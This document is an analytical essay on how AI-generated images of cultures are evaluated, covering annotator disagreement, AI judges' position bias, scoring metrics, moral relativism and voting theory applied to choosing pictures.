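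The complaints varied by country. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned details stated in the prompt. Annotators in Japan and Iran mostly pointed out things the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes. The generators may know less about Japan and Iran, or annotators there may expect more of a picture. CULTURALFRAMES can't separate these explanations because annotators in each of its ten countries judged only pictures about their own country, so it can't show how a German and an Iranian would read the same picture.

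Nayak and colleagues also compared people's ratings with automatic metrics. UnifiedReward, a model trained on people's ratings and preferences, had the highest correlation for how well an image matched its prompt, at 0.31. VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o for a score and an explanation, reached 0.30. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.38, which makes the best metrics look nearly as good as a person.

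But a metric could reach a correlation higher than 0.38. Suppose each person's rating is the sum of a view that the country's annotators share and a personal remainder. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.38, the shared view correlates with one person's ratings at √0.38, or about 0.62. A metric that captured the shared view perfectly could therefore reach about twice UnifiedReward's correlation. It would still miss the personal remainder, which includes the readings of minorities within the country.

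A metric can also give a reasonable score for the wrong reason. Four language models compared VIEScore's explanations with the annotators' complaints and rated the match 2.19 out of 5 on average. Giving VIEScore the instructions written for the human annotators raised the match to 2.37 and its correlation with human ratings from 0.30 to 0.32. Training raised the correlation more than instructions did. UnifiedReward reached 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built on, although its training data didn't focus on culture.

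### When an AI judge picks the picture

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) tested what happens when a developer lets a judge choose which image a user receives, which a correlation doesn't show. The test used 300 prompts from CULTURALFRAMES, 30 for each country. For each prompt, the judge chose one of three or four existing images, and Seo looked up the average rating people had given it. The main judge was a small version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A later test used a version with 8 billion.

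| Method of choosing | Average human rating of the chosen image, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.730 |
| Smaller judge | 0.770 |
| Smaller judge, majority vote over three orders | 0.795 |
| CLIP similarity to the prompt | 0.799 |
| Larger judge | 0.827 |
| Best available image | 0.929 |

The smaller judge did little better than chance, partly because it favoured whichever image came first. It picked the first image 49 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for an unbiased judge. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it chose the first image in all three orders, so the user would have received a picture rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 depending only on the order. The larger judge had almost no bias toward the first image, though changing the order still changed its choice for 43 percent of prompts.

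Seo also calculated regret, which is the best available image's rating minus the chosen image's. The smaller judge's regret averaged 0.160 overall but 0.275 on prompts about Japan, about the same as choosing at random on those prompts (0.266). Voting over the three orders lowered the highest regret for any country to 0.186. Thirty prompts per country are too few to rank the countries reliably, but these results show how an overall average can hide high regret for one country.

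Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Seo paired the smaller Qwen judge with an even weaker model that also favoured early images. On the 59 prompts where the two agreed, their choices were 0.06 points worse than random. Agreement among AI judges could be just as misleading if they share a bias toward one country's conventions.

### How to score a judge when groups differ

Suppose a group of American raters gives a picture of convenience-store food an average rating of 2, and an equally large group of Chinese raters gives it an average of 4. The average of all the ratings is 3. An AI judge that rates the picture 3 has zero error against the combined average, but its rating is one point away from each group's average.

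*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lists many earlier studies that compared judges with people by hit rate. This measure reduces people's ratings to one label, which discards their disagreement, then reduces the judge's ratings to another label and counts how often the two match.

One alternative is per-pool error, which compares the judge with each pool separately. The worst-pool error is the larger of the two. A third option asks the judge to predict the whole spread of answers, and then measures the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement, uses two such distances:

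- Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each answer. It suits answers without an order, such as "a greeting", "an insult" and "no meaning".
- Wasserstein distance suits rating scales because it also counts how far apart the answers are. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in the competition, explains it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the distance.

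To compare the measures, suppose that every American annotator gives the picture a 2 and every Chinese annotator gives it a 4. If a judge predicts that everyone will give it a 3, half of the predicted answers have to move down and half up by one point each, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The last column of the table compares each prediction with all the answers together.

| The judge's prediction | Error against the pooled average | Error for the American pool | Error for the Chinese pool | Worst-pool error | Wasserstein distance, pools combined |
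|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone gives 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Half give 2 and half give 4, groups unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Americans give 4, Chinese annotators give 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Americans give 2, Chinese annotators give 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Worst-pool error detects a judge that matches only one pool's ratings, but among judges that can give only one number, it gives the best score to one that answers 3, which nobody chose. The distance between combined distributions detects this false compromise but gives a perfect score to a judge that swaps the two pools' ratings. Only the per-pool errors identify the last judge in the table as the best, and only because that judge can give a separate answer for each pool.

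Per-pool averages can also hide disagreement within a pool. If half the Americans gave the picture a 1 and half gave it a 3, a judge that predicted a 2 for all of them would match the American average, though no American gave a 2. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual American ratings would be 1, so measuring it within each pool would reveal the error.

Worst-pool error also depends on whether errors are averaged across pictures before or after the worse pool is chosen. Suppose one judge gives the American rating for one such picture and the Chinese rating for another, while a second judge gives both pictures a 3. If errors are averaged first, both judges have an error of 1 for each pool, so their worst-pool errors are the same. If the worse pool is chosen for each picture first, the average is 2 for the first judge and 1 for the second. A benchmark should state which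 calculation it uses.

Even a perfect judge would also seem to serve a small pool of annotators worse than a large one, because the small pool's average rating is less reliable. If individual ratings vary around a pool's true average with a standard deviation of 1, the average of five people will typically miss the true value by about 0.36 points, and the average of fifty by about 0.11. Developers can allow for this by recalculating the judge's error many times with random samples of annotators and reporting the range.

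In VOIR DIRE, the American and Chinese pools' average ratings of Chinese images were 2.16 points apart, so a judge that copied the Chinese pool exactly would have an error of 2.16 for the American pool. The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 with an American persona and a prompt in Chinese, had an error of 1.26. It came closer to the American pool's ratings than an exact copy of the Chinese pool would, but it was still far from representing the American pool.

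Ananthram and colleagues use a ratio, dividing a model's accuracy on Western images and labels by its accuracy on East Asian ones. A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. Nearly all the older models they tested scored above 1, and asking questions in Chinese lowered the ratio much more when the model had learned from large amounts of Chinese text. The ratio is useful only alongside the two accuracies. A model that is right 20 percent of the time for both groups has a ratio of 1, but a model that is right 80 percent of the time for the Western group and 70 percent for the East Asian group serves both better, despite its ratio of 1.14.

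### One correct label per country

NORMVIZ takes the majority answer of three annotators from one country as each image's correct label. This avoids averaging across countries, but it can still average over differences within a country.

Suppose 90 percent of people in one country object to a gesture, and 30 percent do in another country of the same size. Across both countries 60 percent object, so a benchmark with a single label would mark the gesture "inappropriate". That label would contradict 10 percent of people in the first country and 70 percent in the second, or 40 percent overall. A separate label for each country would halve the overall figure to 20 percent, but would still contradict 10 percent of people in the first country and 30 percent in the second.

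Requiring two of three annotators to agree also does little to exclude disputed images. With three possible answers (appropriate, inappropriate and neutral), an image lacks a majority only if every annotator chooses a different one. If a country is divided 60 to 40 between "inappropriate" and "neutral", three annotators will always produce a majority, which will be "inappropriate" 65 percent of the time and "neutral" 35 percent. A model that always gave the country's true majority view would be marked wrong on about a third of such images. Three votes per image are too few to show how many images in NORMVIZ are this divided.

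Yerukola and colleagues can reasonably defend using a single label, because they ask models to classify behaviour by a country's social norms, not to predict what each person likes. The label is harder to defend as a measure of preferences, so it becomes a problem when a developer uses it to decide what people in a country want to see.

The low agreement in CULTURALFRAMES suggests that people within a country often disagree about images. Alpha was 0.32 for how well images matched their prompts and 0.36 for overall ratings, even though the three people judging each image came from the same country. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness and personal taste. Benchmarks could record it by storing the share of annotators who chose each answer, then score models by how closely their distribution of answers matches the annotators'.

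Another approach is to vary the criteria as well as the labels. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,410 pairs of artworks and expert critiques from eight collections or traditions. Each collection or tradition has its own list of 25 to 30 criteria, so an ink painting isn't graded on how realistic its shadows are. Critiques of Chinese paintings consider ideas such as *qiyun*, or "spirit resonance", while those of Western paintings consider perspective and the contrast of light and dark.

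Separate criteria don't ensure that several readings are represented, however. The experts agreed well on whether a critique covered a given criterion, but two critics can both discuss a painting's symbolism and disagree about what it means. One specialist wrote all the critiques of Korean art, and a second expert reviewed them. Specialists may also read a painting quite differently from other people who grew up with the tradition.

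### Thick evaluation

In all the measures so far, researchers write the question and the result is a number. Qadri and colleagues argue that this is too "thin" for judging how a picture represents a culture. In the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word, a thin description of a wink covers only the closing of an eyelid, while a thick one includes whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of someone else's wink. In a thick evaluation of a picture, the people it portrays say what it means to them and decide which qualities matter.

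The 37 South Asian participants first commented alone on images made from their own prompts, then met for workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. They later sorted the participants' comments into five kinds:

| Kind of problem | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower with the wrong form |
| Missing elements | Sri Lankan scenes without post offices or railway stations |
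| Lack of specificity | A sari style from northern India standing for the whole country |
| Incoherence | Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns at the Sinhalese new year |
| Unwanted connotations | Beards on all the Pakistani men, which suggest a Western stereotype |

A yes-or-no question works for the tower because there is only one, and anyone can compare the picture with a photograph of it. It works badly for the beards because each bearded man could be an accurate picture of somebody in Pakistan, and the problem appears only when all the men pictured have beards.

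Discussion also changed what participants wanted. In Pakistan, one participant asked whether pictures of their cities should be "very clean", without electricity poles, and concluded that this wouldn't be accurate. The group also argued about women's clothes. Some thought showing only traditional dress made Pakistan look backward, while another participant replied that traditional dress represented the culture better than the clothes of a small minority. Someone then suggested that one picture in four could show a woman in a more modern setting. A rating form would have recorded high and low scores for the same image but would not have produced this suggestion.

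Many benchmarks can't evaluate stereotypes that appear only across a set of images. CULTURALFRAMES has one image per generator for each prompt, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes stereotypes hard to identify. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes a more suitable method. Evaluators write down what they expect before generating any images, fill in the same prompt template for their own country, and compare ranges of images instead of single ones. Writing down expectations first also makes it easier to notice what is missing from the images.

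Thick evaluation has serious drawbacks. The workshops alone took about 148 hours of participants' time, and a new generator would need new discussions. Qadri and colleagues accept that the method is hard to scale and don't claim that their results apply outside the places they studied. They also leave open how developers should use the results to change a model. A confident speaker could sway a group, so the view it settles on may not be the most common one. A workshop with 11 people also can't show what share of Pakistanis object to the beards.

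Qadri and colleagues want thick methods to complement thin ones, and the two can be used in sequence. A workshop could establish that beards are a concern, a survey could measure how many people share it, and an AI judge could count the beards in thousands of generated pictures. People would then have chosen what the judge measures, and a developer could check its counts without first deciding how many beards would be right.

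## Whose reading should count when readings conflict?

A company that generates pictures has to choose how many beards to show in them. Counting the beards in generated pictures doesn't settle how many there should be, and Pakistanis disagree about it. Before this choice comes a question philosophers have long debated, which is whether two cultures that judge the same act differently have different values or understand the act differently. An explanation can clear up a misunderstanding, but people who understand each other perfectly and still disagree need another way to decide.

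### Different values or different meanings?

In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that cultures differ mainly in how they understand an act. One of his examples was lending money at interest, which was a sin in biblical times and is routine today. As Ragsdale explains in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker thought that people now apply the same principle to a different kind of loan. People then mostly borrowed because they were in need, so a lender who charged interest profited from their hardship. A modern business borrows to make money, so it seems fair to give the lender a share.

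Solomon Asch, another psychologist, developed the idea in 1952. He held that the value people give an act depends on its meaning, which depends on the context. He thought moral absolutists and relativists both wrongly treat an act as the same thing wherever it happens. Absolutists then call it right or wrong everywhere, while relativists notice that people judge it differently and conclude that those people have conflicting values.

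Ragsdale found some support for this by asking people to rank values and explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked equality first had a very different idea of it from those who ranked it last. But people may also choose a definition that justifies the priority they already gave a value.

In *Ethical Relativism*, the philosopher Richard Brandt (1967) calls a disagreement about values "fundamental" only if it would remain after both sides agreed about the nature of the act. He imagines a group that approves of children killing their feeble parents because it believes the parents need this for their welfare in the afterlife. People horrified by the practice might still agree that children should do whatever is best for their parents in the long run, in which case the two sides would disagree only about the afterlife.

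Brandt had already looked for fundamental disagreements among the Hopi of the American Southwest in a 1954 study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* retells his best-known case. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long, and one informant said that nobody objected. Brandt searched for a belief that would explain this, but his informants didn't think that animals were unable to feel pain or that the birds would be rewarded after death. He concluded that Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

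Michele Moody-Adams, also a philosopher, used Duncker's idea against Brandt. She argued that if everything people do has a meaning specific to their surroundings, an outsider can never be sure that both sides are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that this doubt would count equally against any claim that cultures secretly agree, and that careful interviews can reveal a good deal. This seems right, but Brandt could rule out only the explanations he thought of, and a belief he never asked about might explain the case of the birds.

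Duncker's view has the opposite weakness. No observation could refute it if every difference in judgment counts as proof of a difference in meaning. A fair test has to measure what people think an act means separately from how they judge it.

Later studies came closer to such a test. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen cars when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but both groups treated the thief alike. The two groups probably didn't disagree about the facts of the fight.

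Two critics, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, replied that the letters show only how strongly people disapprove. They preferred a study from Chiapas, Mexico, in which rural Maya thought causing a harm by acting was no worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Maya in a nearby town, like Western internet users, thought acting was considerably worse.

Philosophers haven't settled whether moral disagreements reflect real differences in values. *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* defends a view going back to David Hume that shared principles can explain every case so far. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's reply that these explanations fail for many disputes, such as whether people may eat animals or sacrifice one innocent person to save a hundred. The Chiapas study seems to be the best evidence of a real difference in values, because people judged the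 same harms. It also found that difference between a village and a town of the same people.

### Which disputes over pictures have an answer?

Duncker's account fits the circle gesture very well. Turks and Argentinians presumably agree that a greeting card shouldn't insult the guests. The MC-SIGNS annotators for the two countries gave opposite verdicts on the gesture, but these don't conflict, because each is a claim about a local convention that a large enough survey could confirm or refute.

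Some differences that look like taste may come from experience. Americans and Chinese people who disagree about convenience-store food, one of the subjects in VOIR DIRE, may all prefer fresh food but have shopped in different stores.

A dispute over whether anyone may publish pictures of unveiled women is harder to explain as a difference in how people read images. Two viewers can agree about who the woman is, where she is standing and what a headscarf means to those who wear one. If one thinks nobody should publish the picture and the other thinks the woman should decide, a note about local customs won't resolve their disagreement.

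Duncker might still look for a disagreement about facts. The first viewer may think that the woman never agreed to the photograph, and a developer can check whether she did. Or the viewer may believe that God commands women to cover their hair. Some philosophers would call this a religious disagreement rather than a moral one, but developers can't resolve it, so in practice they have to handle it like a conflict of values.

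### Why disagreement doesn't prove relativism

It is tempting to conclude that each side is right for its own culture. Brandt shows how many steps this takes by separating three claims:

- Descriptive relativism is the claim that people have fundamentally different values.
- Metaethical relativism is the claim that such conflicts don't always have one correct answer.
- Normative relativism is the claim that if a person's group considers something wrong, it is wrong for that person.

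The first claim doesn't entail the second, because one side may be mistaken. People can reason badly, lack information or believe what suits them. To reach metaethical relativism, a philosopher also has to show that some disputes would continue even if both sides had all the information and reasoned well.

Even then, relativism is only one of the conclusions someone could draw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), they could decide instead that nobody knows the moral truth, or that moral judgments are neither true nor false. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, quoted in the same encyclopedia's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), argued from people's disagreements that nothing is good or bad "by nature". This differs from the relativist claim that a thing can be good in Athens and bad in Persia. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*,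 argues that disagreement about right and wrong doesn't undermine the belief in objective moral facts at all.

The second claim doesn't entail the third either, nor does it entail that people should be tolerant. If moral truth varies from society to society, then "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them. David Wong, one of relativism's main defenders, once filled this gap with a separate principle, that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them. So "values are relative" doesn't by itself give a company a reason to remove a picture or to keep it.

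A relativist would also have to say whose standards apply. Philosophers distinguish appraiser relativism, which uses the standards of the person judging, from agent relativism, which uses those of the person being judged. For a picture, the choice is roughly between the viewer's standards and those of the people shown.

### Five ways to choose

Following the conventions of whoever will see the picture works well for gestures. Brandt's example of elderly parents suggests why. In a society that expects sons to look after their fathers, nobody else will do it if a son doesn't, so the expectation helps create a real duty. Similarly, where everybody sees the circle as an insult, a company that prints it will insult people whatever it intended.

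But Brandt doubted that a society's disapproval of tennis on Sundays makes it wrong to play. The difference seems to be that nobody depends on others staying off the court. People who reject the disapproval of unveiled women in pictures see it as similar to the tennis rule. Its supporters may reply that they do depend on others, because one family can't keep a street modest by itself.

The second policy is to let the people in the picture decide. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* gives a good reason for this. Many people in Kenya see little point in educating blind children because their job prospects are so limited, so the community wanted pictures of blind students in school and at work. A sighted viewer might reject such pictures as unrealistic, but the community hopes to change that viewer's expectations.

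This policy is much less attractive when the people shown are powerful. A ruling party, for example, would probably reject cartoons that satirize it. Someone also has to speak for the group, and a single representative may not share every member's views.

A third approach gives priority to whoever bears the harm. Its main advantage is that it accounts for how much is at stake for each person, which a simple count of choices ignores. If one viewer slightly prefers a picture that exposes another viewer to ridicule at work, their preferences shouldn't cancel out.

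The approach is difficult because "harm" covers so much. Wang and colleagues found that comments about harmful images expressed concerns about purity, a moral value related to disgust, which the safety guidelines didn't cover. A devout viewer may say that a picture of an unveiled woman harms him, while a woman may say that removing it harms her. People also object on behalf of others who don't mind, as may have happened with the image that every non-Black annotator called unsafe and every Black annotator called safe. The approach is more convincing if developers give more weight to what happens to people because of a picture, such as mockery, danger or a lost job, than to the discomfort of knowing it exists.

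Some limits might apply everywhere. According to Brandt, most social scientists of the 1960s thought that disapproval of homicide and cruelty was universal, partly because a society without such values could hardly survive. The philosophers Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have proposed a minimal morality that all societies share, and even Wong accepts that human needs limit which moralities can be true. Such a minimum would exclude a picture that encourages people to kill their neighbours. The Community Scorers researchers set a limit of their own by removing offensive images of deformed bodies before any representative saw them.

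However, a floor leaves most disputes open. Wong thinks many different moralities fit within the limits. People can also share a rule but apply it differently. The Hopi, for example, might have condemned cruelty without considering a child's game with a bird cruel. A developer could raise the floor until it settled the question of headscarves, but it would then be one side's values presented as a minimum for everyone.

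Finally, people who can't agree on an answer may agree on a procedure. Discussion can produce solutions that no rating form offers, such as the suggestion in the Pakistani workshop that one picture in four show a woman in a more modern setting. Wong argues in his later work that any adequate morality must value "accommodation", which includes compromising with opponents and preserving relationships with them.

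Procedures can also favour people with more power. The philosopher Gilbert Harman traces some moral duties to implicit agreements between people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism points out that weaker members of a society may accept an agreement only because refusing would be unwise, which gives it little moral authority. Workshop organisers hold power too, because they decide whom to invite and usually what to ask them.

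### Three cases

In the first case, a phone company wants a picture of a happy customer for an advertisement in Turkey. If the customer is making the circle gesture, each of the five approaches either supports or permits replacing the picture, since the company loses nothing by using a smile instead.

If the customer is a woman, the company also has to decide whether to show her in a headscarf. It can't settle this by appealing to "Turkish culture", because Turks have argued about headscarves for decades, or by asking the people depicted, because some Turkish women cover their hair and others don't. The company can represent both groups across a series of advertisements, but not in a single picture. Neither picture does much harm by itself, but a policy of never showing one of the groups might. Private requests are simpler, because when someone asks for a picture of her own family, her wishes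 should outweigh any estimate of what her country prefers.

The second case is a welcome screen that shows the same picture to everyone. The company can't defer to the viewers' culture, because they come from hundreds of cultures. It could give every country a veto, but each additional veto could rule out more pictures. If each country rejected 5 percent of pictures, independently of the others, about 60 percent would survive ten countries (0.95¹⁰) and only 8 percent would survive fifty (0.95⁵⁰). Real objections overlap, so more pictures would survive than this, but those pictures would probably be rather dull.

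It makes sense to honour a veto when nobody loses much from the change. No group needs the circle gesture on a welcome screen. A veto on unveiled women is different because it would remove a large share of the world's women, including some who live in the countries where viewers object. Showing different pictures in different countries would still leave those women out of the pictures their neighbours see. Here the interests of the people depicted seem to outweigh the viewers' discomfort. The same reasoning supports keeping pictures of women in headscarves when some viewers dislike them.

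In the third case, a group's majority reading demeans a minority within the group. Suppose 100 annotators in a European country compare two pictures of "a pickpocket", and most prefer the one with a Roma man because it matches what they expect. Five of the annotators are Roma, and all five reject it. A label for the whole country would record a clear preference for the stereotype.

Deferring to the viewers' culture gives a bad answer here. Local convention can't justify that answer, because the Roma annotators know the stereotype as well as anyone. Deferring to the people depicted, or to those who bear the harm, would lead a developer to reject the picture. A universal floor would lead to the same decision only if it required respect for minorities as well as prohibiting violence. A procedure could lead to either decision, depending on whether it gave the Roma 5 votes in 100 or a veto.

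The same problem can arise within a minority. If men lead the organisation that speaks for the Roma, it may approve pictures of family life that many Roma women dislike. Asking smaller and smaller groups doesn't remove the problem, but a developer can at least ask the people a picture might demean and let individuals object to what their representatives approved.

### Does sorting people by culture stereotype them?

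Each of these cases involves sorting people by country, religion or ethnicity, and critics say this is already a form of stereotyping. Wainryb makes this argument about psychology in *Moral Development in Culture*. Researchers have described whole continents as "individualistic" or "collectivistic", as if their inhabitants shared one outlook. A 2002 review of many studies found that the differences between the two kinds of society were neither large nor systematic.

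People question their culture's rules as well as absorb them. Wainryb cites studies in which four- and five-year-olds, mostly in North America, already argued with their parents about what they could decide for themselves. Adults, especially those with less power, also resist customs. Someone who assumes that all members of a culture agree will therefore tend to overlook the people that respect for culture was meant to help. The psychologist Per Gjerde complains that research based on this assumption treats each person as an "exchangeable item".

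Evidence from annotators supports part of this criticism, since country or ethnicity is a poor predictor of how any one person will judge a picture. People also belong to several groups at once, and a Turkish Catholic may find that people in her country and people in her church read the same picture differently.

But ignoring groups isn't neutral, because pooled choices usually favour the largest group's reading. Some of Wainryb's opponents also worry that without culture, only vague generalities about people would remain. She replies that studying people's varied experiences reveals more diversity than comparing cultures does. She objects to treating cultures as uniform, but accepts comparisons that allow for disagreement within them.

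For pictures, this suggests using group data to learn what a picture can mean in a place, and asking individuals what they like. A designer who has never been to Turkey can use the finding that most people asked there know a gesture as an insult, but assuming that a particular user will be offended because she is Turkish is stereotyping, even when the guess is right. Developers can avoid much of this problem by publishing the share of people in each country who gave each answer, and by letting users change any setting that was chosen based on their location. The Roma annotators would still have to identify themselves as Roma for anyone to notice their objection, and some might have good reasons not to.

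### Why no voting rule is neutral

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, shows that a developer can't avoid these choices by collecting everyone's rankings and applying such a rule. Suppose 100 people rank three pictures of women in a city street. All the women wear headscarves in the first picture, none do in the second, and some do in the third.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
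|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All with headscarves | Mixed | None with headscarves |
| 35 | None with headscarves | Mixed | All with headscarves |
| 25 | Mixed | None with headscarves | All with headscarves |

Each of the three pictures wins under some reasonable rule, even though people's rankings stay the same. If the picture with the most first choices wins, the developer shows the women with headscarves, a picture that 60 people ranked last. If the picture with the fewest first choices is eliminated and the other two go to a second round, the mixed picture drops out, its 25 supporters switch to the women without headscarves, and that picture wins by 60 to 40. If the developer compares the pictures two at a time, the mixed one wins, beating the picture with headscarves by 60 to 40 and the one without by 65 to 35. A reward model trained by the Bradley-Terry rule would also score the mixed picture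 highest if every pair came up equally often.

Comparing pairs doesn't always produce a winner, even though it looks like the fairest of these rules. Suppose three equal groups rank three pictures of a wedding guest, in which the guest makes the circle, holds a glass or waves. The first group ranks them circle, glass, wave; the second ranks them glass, wave, circle; and the third ranks them wave, circle, glass. Two thirds of people then prefer the circle to the glass, two thirds prefer the glass to the wave, and two thirds prefer the wave to the circle.

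In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule escapes all such problems. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and set four conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
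4. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Each condition seems modest, but no rule can meet all four. Comparing pairs fails because the results can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Borda count, which the Bradley-Terry rule follows, breaks the third condition. That is why two clumsy drawings of a guest with a glass could change which of two other pictures scored higher.

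There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. If the options can be arranged along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite, comparing pairs gives a consistent ranking as long as there are no ties. The headscarf pictures fit this pattern, with the mixed one in the middle, but many sets of pictures don't. Developers could also ask how much each picture bothers people and choose the one that causes the least distress. They would then have to decide whether one person's "a lot" equals another's, which they can't tell from the answers alone.

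A 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen implies that giving groups control over pictures of themselves can also conflict with what everyone wants. For example, a poster could show a wedding from a reserved community, a wedding from an outgoing one, or a landscape. Each community may choose between its own wedding and the landscape. The reserved community likes the landscape best, then its own wedding, then the outgoing community's, which it finds immodest. The outgoing community likes the reserved community's wedding best, then its own, then the landscape. The reserved community therefore chooses the landscape over its own wedding, and the outgoing community chooses its own wedding over the landscape. That leaves the outgoing community's wedding on the poster, although both communities prefer the reserved community's.

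Arrow's problem does not arise when there are only two pictures. The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority vote is then the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one more vote break a tie. But the dispute over the pickpocket is about whether to treat all voters alike. A developer who gives the five Roma annotators a veto deliberately breaks May's first condition, while one who counts all 100 votes equally has decided that the people targeted by the stereotype should get no extra say.
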